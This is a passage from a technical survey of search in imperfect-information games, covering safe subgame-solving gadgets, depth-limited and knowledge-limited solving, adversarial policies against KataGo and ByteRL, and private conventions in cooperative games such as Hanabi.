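A penalty limits how far a search can adapt to its simulated opponent, but that opponent still plays like the base policy. Poker researchers developed searches in which the simulated opponent chooses its own play, so the program has to find a policy that works against whatever the opponent picks. The opponent can choose how it played before the current position and how it will play beyond the point where the search stops.

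### Solving the rest of the game with a fixed past

Solving a subgame (the rest of the game from the current situation) means computing an equilibrium for both players, so the opponent's later replies are as good as the solver can make them. But the solver also needs the probability of each hidden position at the start of the subgame, which depends on how the opponent has played so far.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show the danger with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. The first player can then sell the coin or play. Selling earns the first player 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails. If the first player plays, the second player guesses how the coin landed, and the first player loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The second player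 can also forfeit, which gives the first player 1 and is never a good idea.

The second player's best policy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. The first player then earns as much by playing as by selling, and averages 0.

Suppose instead that the second player's base policy is to guess heads 50% of the time, guess tails 25% and forfeit 25%. The first player's base policy is to play 75% of the time with heads and 50% with tails, so the coin is heads in 60% of the games that reach the second player. A search that takes this 60% as given will guess heads every time. The first player can then sell heads and play tails for an average of 0.75, compared with at most 0.50 against the second player's base policy.

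This is the same failure as in Matching Pennies. Brown and Sandholm call the method unsafe subgame solving, and some later papers call it Bayesian.

### The resolving gadget

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, found a way to remove the fixed belief about the opponent's past. Their gadget game works as follows:

1. For each piece of hidden information the opponent might have, calculate the most it could earn in the subgame against the base policy. In Coin Toss this is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails.
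2. Draw a starting position using only the probabilities of chance events and the searching player's own earlier moves. In Coin Toss, heads and tails each get 50%.
3. Let the opponent either exit, taking the payoff from step 1, or enter the subgame.
4. Solve this larger game and use the searching player's half of the solution.

The opponent can always exit, so it earns at least the exit payoff. The searching player can always keep the base policy, which stops the opponent from earning more than the exit payoff. In an exact solution, the opponent never earns more by entering the subgame than it could have earned against the base policy, whatever hidden information it has. It therefore gains nothing by changing its earlier play to reach the subgame, so the new policy is no more exploitable than the base policy.

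In Coin Toss, if the second player guesses heads with probability h and tails with probability t, the first player earns 1 − 2h by playing with heads and 1 − 2t by playing with tails. To keep these at or below the exit payoffs, h must be at least 50% and t at least 25%.

| Second player's policy | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | First player's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
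| Unsafe solution | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| One gadget solution | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Another gadget solution | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Maxmargin solution | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Best policy | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0 |

The base policy also meets the conditions, so the search may return it unchanged, including its forfeits. The maxmargin method searches for the largest improvement it can guarantee for every piece of hidden information the opponent might have. In this game, its result is still worse than the best gadget solution.

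The gadget also rules out the best policy, because it would let the first player earn 0.50 by playing heads, above the exit payoff of 0. Brown and Sandholm point out that this restriction is unnecessary. Against the base policy, a first player who plays heads gives up the 0.50 available from selling. The search can add this "gift" to the exit payoff for heads, which makes the best policy possible. If several subgames can follow the same mistake, the search has to limit the total it adds across them, or the opponent could gain more than it gave up.

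Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, instead select among the gadget's solutions by making the opponent enter with a tiny probability even when it would rather exit. They set these probabilities in proportion to the base policy's play. This makes the searching player respond sensibly to every entry. In small games, the change sometimes cut exploitability by more than half.

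In Coin Toss, the search would select the 75/25 solution, which gets rid of the forfeits but is still as exploitable as the base policy. The base policy wrongly implies that a first player who plays usually has heads. With the exit option, this error can make the search miss a possible improvement but cannot make the result worse than the base policy.

### When the guarantee holds

The proof applies to two-player zero-sum games in which players remember everything they have seen and done. It also needs the following:

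- The subgame includes every position that the players' shared knowledge leaves open.
- The exit payoffs are the opponent's best-response values against the base policy.
- The solver reaches an exact equilibrium of the gadget game.
- When the program searches again later in the game, the new exit payoffs and starting probabilities take its earlier changes into account.

Exploitability can rise if the solution is inexact, but Burch and colleagues show that the increase is at most (n − 1)ε₁ + ε₂. Here ε₁ is the exploitability of the original subgame policy, ε₂ is the error in solving the gadget game, and n is the number of situations each player can tell apart at the start of the subgame, added up over both players. This bound is weak when there is a lot of hidden information, because n is very large.

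Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in a version of Texas hold'em that ends after the first three shared cards. Their base policies came from simplified games that sorted 1,286,792 situations into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand:

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
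| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving gadget | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Gadget with estimated payoffs | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did much better than the two guaranteed methods until the base policy became good, and then it made the policy almost ten times as exploitable. That was its only failure in nine tests, which included two other poker games. In the other eight, it reduced exploitability by a factor of at least four. Those eight results alone would have given little reason to expect the failure.

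The method in the last row replaces the exit payoffs with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well. It also adds the gifts and allows for errors in the estimates. It lacks the full guarantee but did well in every test. These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

### Several values where the search stops

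Libratus searched only when it could solve to the end of the game. In longer games, a search has to stop early and assign a value to each position where it stops, called a leaf. Ataraxos uses one value per leaf, its network's prediction of the outcome under self-play.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show that one value for each position where the search stops is not enough, even when the values are exact. They use rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes whenever either player chooses scissors. At equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. The searching player chooses first, in secret, and the search stops before the opponent moves. If the opponent then plays its equilibrium policy, rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0, so the search cannot use these values to work out how often to choose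 each move.

The solution is to let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, each with its own set of leaf values. The opponent must make the same choice at all leaves it cannot tell apart. Otherwise, it could respond to a hidden move as though it had seen that move.

If the searching player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, it averages p − 2s against "always rock", 2s − r against "always paper" and 2r − 2p against "always scissors". The equilibrium guarantees an average of 0, so the search looks for a policy that scores at least 0 against every strategy on offer:

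| Strategies available to the opponent | Condition added | A policy the search could return | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play only | None | Always scissors | −2 |
| Also always paper | r ≤ 2s | Always scissors | −2 |
| Also always rock | 2s ≤ p | Always paper | −2 |
| Also always scissors | p ≤ r | 40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors | 0 |

The conditions force the equilibrium, r = p = 2s, only once the last strategy is included. Until then, the search can still return a policy that loses every round to some opponent.

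Brown and colleagues prove that offering the opponent every deterministic strategy would be enough, given an equilibrium policy for the searching player and safeguards like the gadget's at the start of the subgame. That is infeasible in any large game, but a few strategies give the opponent more options in poker than in this example because it chooses separately in each situation it can distinguish. With ten strategies and 100 such situations, it has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

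They generated the strategies in two ways. One was to compute a good response to the search's current solution, add it to the list and solve again. The other was to distort the base policy, for example by multiplying its probability of folding by ten and rescaling. A player who folded 20% of the time, called 50% and raised 30% would then fold 71% of the time.

In one test, the opponent opened with a bet size that the base policy did not include. With one value per leaf, the search's response was more exploitable than the response obtained by treating the bet as one of the included sizes. With 16 values per leaf, the search's response was almost as good as if the base policy had included the bet.

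The poker program Modicum also played two leading programs, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot. Its base policy lost 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Baby Tartanian8. Search with one value per leaf reduced the loss to 10, and search with several values won 6. Search with one value per leaf therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. Against Slumbot, the results were −11, −1 and +11, but the margins of error were too wide to show that the extra values helped.

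Pluribus, the six-player poker program described by Brown and Sandholm (2019), lets every player choose among four strategies at each leaf: the base policy and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. The searching player also chooses, whereas in the 2018 method only the opponent could. Pluribus defeated elite professionals even though its methods are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. Those wins reflect the whole program, so they do not show how much the choice of strategies contributed.

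### The cost of hidden information

A gadget game has to cover the whole common-knowledge set, meaning all the positions that both players know are possible, know the other knows are possible, and so on. A player's policy for hands it does not hold still matters because it determines what the opponent can infer from a bet.

In two-player Texas hold'em, the common-knowledge set contains at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands. Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, is much harder. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that one player often has a million positions to consider, while the common-knowledge set can contain 10¹⁸. They give an example of two positions connected only by nine levels of "I think that you think". At the start of Stratego, each player has more than 10³³ possible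 arrangements, so the set contains more than 10⁶⁶ pairs.

Sokota and colleagues point out in their work on update equivalence that a game with no public information has no smaller subgame, so the search would have to solve the whole game. Their one-step method avoids this by working only on the current decision.

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) describes knowledge-limited subgame solving. In the basic version, the search keeps only positions that the searching player still considers possible and freezes that player's policy everywhere else. The opponent can still choose its replies, but the safety guarantee no longer holds.

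In their counterexample, the searching player sees a random number from 1 to 100, and then both players secretly choose heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The base policy chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so an opponent who always chooses heads wins 0.04 per game on average.

When the number is 37, the search treats the policy for the other 99 numbers as fixed. Heads is slightly too common overall, and it would still be too common if the program switched to tails only for 37, so the search switches completely to tails for that number. The search makes the same correction for every other number, so the program always chooses tails and the opponent can win every round.

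This kind of overcorrection was rare in Zhang and Sandholm's tests. They applied the method at every decision in ten small games, mostly using base policies with deliberate, systematic mistakes. Exploitability fell in nine games and rose, from 0.0013 to 0.0098, only in one designed to cause problems for the method. Saving each solution for later games instead of using it immediately can restore the method's guarantee, but this takes a lot of storage.

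The 2021 program for Fog of War chess lost 9–1 to the top-rated human on one chess site. Its successor, Obscuro, scored 85.1% against that program over 1,000 games, and Zhang and Sandholm report that Obscuro is stronger than any human player. Unlike the earlier program, Obscuro does not freeze the searching player's policy in nearby situations. On each turn it samples a few hundred of the possible positions, then alternates between solving the resulting game and using the current solution to choose where to extend it. The paper describing Obscuro appeared at ICLR in 2026.

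Obscuro computes both sides' moves during the search, so it has no self-play policy to overfit. However, it relies on the chess engine Stockfish for one value per leaf. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and Sandholm acknowledged that this has no theoretical justification, but argued that it matters less in this game because a position's value depends mostly on which pieces remain. The value of a poker bet or a Stratego bluff is less stable.

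### Comparing the methods in 2026

In August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues compared gadget search, Bayesian search and the one-step method used by Ataraxos. In the first two, unlike the third, the program kept training copies of its networks on the subgame before each move. In gadget search, a small temporary network chose whether the opponent entered the subgame or exited. The payoff for exiting was a network's prediction for self-play, not the opponent's best-response value, so the formal guarantee did not strictly apply. Bayesian search used a fixed magnet and had two versions, one covering the full common-knowledge set and the other only the positions the searching player considered possible.

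In small versions of Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and Battleship, they searched at every decision, merged the results into one policy and calculated its exploitability. They used three base policies per game: one barely trained, one halfway through training and one fully trained. Every method improved the highly exploitable base policies, and gadget search improved them most. Gadget search seemed to make the strongest base policies in Goofspiel and Leduc slightly more exploitable.

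The method designed to be safe was not quite safe in practice. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that a few seconds per decision was too little time to reach equilibrium, and that errors from earlier subgames accumulated. The predicted exit payoffs, sampled positions and simulated games also added noise.

Exploitability was impossible to calculate in the larger games, Goofspiel with ten cards and Battleship on 7×7 and 10×10 boards. In these games, each search played against a base policy from a different training seed, and both sides got the same extra computing time.

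All the longer searches beat the one-step method, and among them Bayesian search often did better than gadget search. More time per move helped the methods that covered the full common-knowledge set but seemed to hurt the knowledge-limited method. Each result came from 300 to 1,500 games. With 500 games and an 80% win rate, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

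Policies trained by the same method from different seeds may still play alike. A further test on the 7×7 Battleship board used two other opponents, one that moved at random and a hand-written program that shot in a checkerboard pattern until it found a ship. The gadget and Bayesian searches again clearly improved on the base policy, though the results did not show which was best, and the one-step method improved on it less. This is better evidence that the gains carry over to unfamiliar opponents, but it comes from a single game.

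### Why the unsafe method often did best

Bayesian search is unsafe because it holds the opponent's past play fixed, but it lets the simulated opponent improve its future replies. An Ataraxos rollout holds both fixed. If the base policy responds badly to a bluff, a Bayesian search can find the right reply and stop bluffing, while a one-step search will keep bluffing because its simulated opponent repeats the mistake. Bayesian search therefore avoids much of the overfitting to bad replies without a gadget.

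Bayesian search still assumed that the opponent's earlier moves followed the base policy. This was probably close to true in these matches, because the opponents came from the same training method. Using those moves to infer which positions are likely helps a search concentrate on them, whereas a search with a gadget also has to guard against unlikely positions. The opponents also did not look for weaknesses in the search, so being exploitable did Bayesian search little harm.

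Kubicek and colleagues offer a more technical explanation, which is that their gadget search scales each training update by the probability that the opponent enters the subgame. If the opponent enters 20% of the time, the updates are a fifth as large, so the search learns less in the same time. A better implementation might therefore close some of the gap.

The ranking also depends on the game. In their January 2026 tests with a different kind of solver, Kubíček and colleagues measured each method's win rate against the rival that did best against it. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and poorly in Liar's Dice. The resolving gadget that used the base policy to choose among solutions did well in both. In their exploitability tests, unsafe solving was good with weak base policies but got worse as the base policies improved, while this gadget performed about as well and kept its guarantee.

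## Planning against a frozen network on purpose: attacks in Go and card games

The opponents in those matches did not look for weaknesses in the programs they faced. To find them, researchers can freeze a program and train a second one, the attacker, to beat it. Like the Ataraxos search, the attacker plans against one network's replies, but it also plays its matches against that network. Its results against other opponents show how specific the weaknesses are to that network.

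In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The game ends when both players pass. KataGo learns by self-play and uses a tree search like AlphaZero's. Its search is usually measured in "visits", or simulated continuations, per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

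### How the attacker consults its victim

The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its parameters. The attacker's own network is much smaller, starts with random parameters and trains by playing against the frozen KataGo. It learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to play like KataGo.

Before each move, the attacker simulates 600 continuations. On its own simulated turns, it chooses moves by nearly the same rule as AlphaZero. On KataGo's turns, it samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. The attacker's own value network scores the positions it reaches.

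This simulation is accurate as long as the real KataGo is not searching. If it is, the simulated KataGo is weaker than the real one. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search on each of its simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

The attacker began training against early, weak KataGo networks because it would have learned little from losing every game to a superhuman one. It moved on to a stronger network each time it won more than half of its games.

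### The pass attack

The first attacker took about 20 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. The attacker secured one corner and left some stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules in use, doomed stones stay on the board during scoring, so KataGo got no points for territory that still contained them.

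A human might also pass in such a position, expecting both players to agree that the stones were dead. But KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues had turned off its features for human-style play. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%, yet it won only 1.2% of the games. The attacker's value network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions, but KataGo's self-play had probably included very few like them.

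The same attacker won far more often when it simulated its opponent accurately. Against KataGo with eight visits per move, it won 15% of games when it simulated KataGo without search and 88% when it simulated the search as well. A small increase in KataGo's search, to 16 visits, cut the attacker's win rate to 8% even with the accurate simulation.

### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The pass attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers trained a new attacker against it, gradually raising KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. Training the new attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

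The new attacker found what the paper calls a cyclic attack. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. Then it slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could often save the ring with a move that a human with a few months' experience might find. But KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

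| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

(The first two rows are for the version with restricted passing and the last two for ordinary KataGo. The restriction made little difference: at 4,096 visits, ordinary KataGo lost 97.3% of games.)

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and had it search each one with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

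KataGo's search scores positions with its value network. If that network misjudges rings, the scores stay wrong until the search gets close to the capture. The attacker also learned to set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 when KataGo searched less.

### An attacker that fits one network

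Both attackers play Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat them, and the ring attacker earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. It loses to amateurs even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Unlike a restricted Nash response, the attackers did not sacrifice any performance against their target to limit their losses to other players.

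The attackers kept simulating KataGo even when they played people, so a better model of human play might have helped them. Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, because the attackers also did badly against other versions of KataGo.

The pass attacker, for example, trained first against an earlier KataGo network and at one stage beat it more than 90% of the time. As it kept training against the newest network, it became so specialized that its win rate against the earlier one fell to about 22%. Yet the earlier network, playing without search, lost every test game even to a player that made random legal moves.

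Similarly, after the ring attacker was retrained against a 2023 version of KataGo, its win rate against the older network at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

### Weaknesses that several networks share

Without retraining, and while still planning against KataGo's replies, the ring attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

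People have done much better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without a computer's help. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else, and still won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

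The attacker's exact moves are tailored to one network, but many Go networks misjudge rings of stones. A person who understands this weakness can adapt to whatever the program plays, while the attacker relies on predicting specific replies.

A search that plans against its own network may therefore look more reliable in matches against similar networks than it is against people, who do not share the weakness.

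### Attempts to repair Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original ring attacker lost all 400 test games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later networks and tried two more.

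**Training on ring positions.** A retrained ring attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits, the attacker won 27%, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another attacker, using a larger ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

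Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't require a ring. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it was less effective when KataGo searched more.

In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker when it used at least 16 visits. But the last attacker won 42% of games against the final version, even when that version used 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the final version, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

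KataGo's networks were convolutional, so they processed the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but a retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

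The researchers conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, and they suspect self-play, which may explore too few kinds of positions.

In the version published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues report that no defense withstood an attacker that could adapt to it. But stopping a fixed attack took much less computing than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. If attacks took less computing to find, a program might be able to train against enough of them to become robust.

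KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *Transformers are here* that the strongest of these networks gives significantly better analysis at about the same speed. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not apply to the new networks. But their own transformer also lost to attacks, which is a reason not to assume that the new design fixes the problem.

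### Does search make a program harder to exploit?

In Go, the attackers' win rates fall as KataGo searches more. This may be because search corrects KataGo's mistakes, or because it makes KataGo harder for the attackers to predict, since they usually simulate KataGo without search.

To separate these, Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, about 300 times as many, it chose a winning move in eight of them. No attacker was involved at that point, so the extra search itself corrected the mistakes. However, the positions came from an older attacker that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits, and the fully trained attacker's traps were harder to detect.

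How well the attacker can predict its opponent also matters. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the attacker lost nine, including five in which it had held a winning position. When its simulation of KataGo included some search, it found the winning move in all five, though the search needed ranged from 10 to 100,000 visits.

### The attack on ByteRL

Legends of Code and Magic is a two-player card game designed for AI research. Each player builds a 30-card deck from a shared pool of 120 cards, then uses it to battle the other player. Neither sees the other's hand or the order of the cards still to come. ByteRL, the program that won the game's 2022 competition, does not search before it acts.

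In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) attacked ByteRL's play in the battle stage. They first trained a network to copy ByteRL's decisions in about 110,000 games. The best copy won 42.4% of games against the original. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to beat ByteRL, which they kept fixed.

The attacker won 90.4% of games when training and testing used the same 32 card pools. With 256 pools it won 80.1%, and with 1,024 only 54.2%. Its advantage may have depended on particular decks, or it may have needed more training to handle a larger variety.

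### A search agent under the same attack

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, added search to networks for the same game. Other researchers had considered search impractical because the opponent's hidden cards can be in about 2¹⁰¹ states at the start of a battle, far too many to list. Rubin's agent samples some of them instead. On each turn, it does the following:

1. Build up to 24 candidate plans, each a sequence of actions for the whole turn.
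2. Sample possible hands and decks for the opponent.
3. Simulate the opponent's next turn after each plan.
4. Score the resulting positions with a value network and average the scores for each plan.
5. Play the plan with the highest average.

The search is "unsound" because nothing guarantees that it approaches equilibrium play, even with unlimited time.

In the strictest test, the agent's network had learned from NeteaseOPD, the competition's runner-up, but never from ByteRL. The agent did not know its opponent's deck, so it guessed by mixing the runner-up's typical choices and random ones in equal parts. Using the official game software and a limit of 200 milliseconds per move, it won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, with a 95% interval of 50.37% to 52.33%. Rubin had fixed the number of games in advance. Without search, the same network won 26.8%, so search added about 24.6 percentage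 points.

Rubin then repeated Haluška and Schmid's attack on ByteRL and ran it on two versions of the search agent, using 32 fixed decks. Each attacker trained until its win rate leveled off:

| Program under attack | Attacker's final win rate |
|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 sampled states | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 sampled states | 69.3% |

If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the attackers averaged 0.80 per game against ByteRL and 0.24 and 0.39 against the search agents. Since the two sides had identical decks and took turns going first, equilibrium play should average about zero. The attackers' scores therefore estimate the least that each program can be exploited.

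The attackers won 28 and 21 percentage points fewer games against the search agents than against ByteRL. In direct play against ByteRL, search with 64 sampled states won 50.5% of games when it guessed the opponent's deck evenly from the card pool, and 56.6% when it based the guess on the runner-up's choices. Apparently, two programs can be close in direct play but differ much more in how easily a determined opponent can exploit them.

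Rubin trained only one attacker per program, so the difference between 61.9% and 69.3% may be due to chance. It could also be real, because fewer samples make the averages noisier, which could make an agent less predictable as well as weaker.

The attacked search agents knew exactly which cards were in their opponent's deck. In games against ByteRL, this knowledge raised the win rate to 59.6%. It may also have helped against the attackers, though that gain is smaller than the drop in the attackers' win rates.

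More seriously, Rubin did not attack the search agents' network with search switched off. ByteRL uses a different network, which remembers earlier turns, so part of the difference in exploitability could come from the networks. Rubin also did not attack the agent that won 51.35% of its games, but expects it to be easier to exploit than the versions in the table.

That agent could not have entered the competition anyway, because it used about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, more than three times the limit. It also relied on a graphics processor, which the organizers might not have provided. ByteRL chose the decks for both sides, so the results cover only the battle stage.

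### Why search helped here and failed in Stratego

Rubin's search plays the plan with the highest average, with no penalty for leaving its network's policy. The Stratego search collapsed without its penalty, but Rubin's gained 24.6 percentage points against an opponent it did not simulate. An unpenalized search can therefore work, at least when its errors are small compared with the improvements it finds.

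The two searches depend on simulated replies to very different degrees. Rubin's search plans its own whole turn using the exact rules, then simulates one opponent turn. Most of the benefit came from comparing complete plans, and searching deeper did not help. Ataraxos changes one move and lets its network choose the next 39, about half of which are the opponent's. The limit of 24 plans may also have worked like a mild penalty, if the network's preferences helped decide which plans the search kept.

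The estimates in the card game were probably also more reliable. Rubin found that different samples of the hidden cards usually led to the same winner, and that players revealed much of the hidden information as they played. Using more than about 32 samples did not improve play. In Stratego, by contrast, a bluff can succeed or fail depending on a single hidden piece. Without the penalty, the Ataraxos search also multiplied small, noisy differences by 500.

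Rubin's network also had more room to improve than the Ataraxos network, which was already very strong. It won barely a quarter of its games against ByteRL, so many of the plans that search found were probably better against any opponent, as with the weak backgammon network that Tesauro and Galperin improved with rollouts.

The experiments also measured different things. The Stratego ratings come from games against test opponents that did not adapt to the search, while Rubin trained an attacker against each program. A search could do well in one test and badly in the other. To compare the games directly, researchers would have to train attackers against the Ataraxos network alone and against its search with and without the penalty. In the card game, they would have to attack Rubin's network without search, then add a penalty to the search and attack that too.

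## Partners and people who do not play like the network

Unlike the attackers in Go and the card games, a partner wants the frozen program to do well, but can still make its plans fail by replying differently from the network it trained with. In cooperative games, self-play often produces private conventions, which are signals that only copies of the network respond to correctly.

### How private conventions arise

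In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a game for two players who cannot communicate to explain the problem. Each player picks one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they both pick the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pick the tenth, and nothing if they pick different levers.

A network that trains with its own copy settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and then scores 1 every time it plays with that copy. A separately trained network also settles on one of the nine, but probably a different one. The two match one time in nine, so their average score is 0.11. Both would have done much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that separately trained networks can single out. A network doesn't learn this through self-play, because the 0.9 lever always pays less with a copy.

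Other-Play randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers for each player during training. A network that always picks "lever 3" then usually fails to match its partner's choice, so it learns to pick the 0.9 lever instead.

The five card colors in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player in every training game. Players then can't learn to use a red hint as a code for "play your first card", because the partner may see the same hint as blue.

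### Self-play and cross-play scores

The usual test for private conventions, like the laser-tag experiments, compares the average score of partners from the same training run with that of partners from separate runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) calls the first average the self-play score and the second the cross-play score. A large gap between them means that the networks rely on conventions from their own training.

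Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi networks with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the design of the network. SAD is a self-play method for Hanabi. The auxiliary task also makes the network predict whether each of its cards is playable or safe to discard. Scores are out of 25:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
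| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they do not reveal the differences in cross-play. In one pair of SAD networks, the first used a hint of a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second card". Other-Play does not remove conventions that treat all colors alike. For example, one of its networks used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card".

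Cross-play scores between networks still do not fully predict how well a network will play with people. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed. Those partners had apparently learned similar habits, which the people did not share.

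*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a method whose first stage produces networks with no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, they scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play. With a bot that imitated human players, they scored only 13.10, and Other-Play scored 12.18 with the same bot. Avoiding private conventions helps a program play with others trained the same way, but the program still has to know the conventions people use.

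*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) improves cross-play without relabeling anything, by adding a bonus for random play during training. With a large enough bonus, an idealized version of the training provably reaches the same policy from any starting point, so cross-play scores equal self-play scores. Random play lowers scores, but the networks can often recover the lost points after training by always choosing their most probable action. The method set a new record for cross-play between seeds in Hanabi, although in some games it cannot find the best policy of this kind.

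All these tests use one team's code. To check whether that makes cross-play look too easy, Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play networks with 11 variants of the code for another cooperative game, Yokai. Networks averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, a difference well within the margin of error. At least for this method and game, different seeds therefore seem to be a fair substitute for different programmers who have agreed on the training method.

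### What the Ataraxos scores in Hanabi measure

In the five-player Hanabi games described earlier, Ataraxos scored more with each additional searcher. Sokota and colleagues found the same with two, three and four players, playing 10,000 games under each condition:

| Players | Score, none searching | Score, all searching | Perfect games, none searching | Perfect games, all searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
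| 2 | 24.454 | 24.654 | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.612 | 24.863 | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 24.466 | 24.852 | 68.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 23.485 | 24.410 | 26.8% | 58.1% |

These are new records for all four versions, and they show that several players can search at once and still understand one another's actions. But all the players started their searches from the same base policy, which each also used to simulate the others, and the penalty kept their play close to it. The scores don't measure how well the players would do with partners from another training run or with people.

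With such partners, the penalty for leaving the base policy might not help much. It mainly discourages rare moves, but a private convention can consist of moves the network makes often. If the network regularly uses a red hint to mean "play your first card", the penalty preserves that habit, and the hint scores well in the rollouts.

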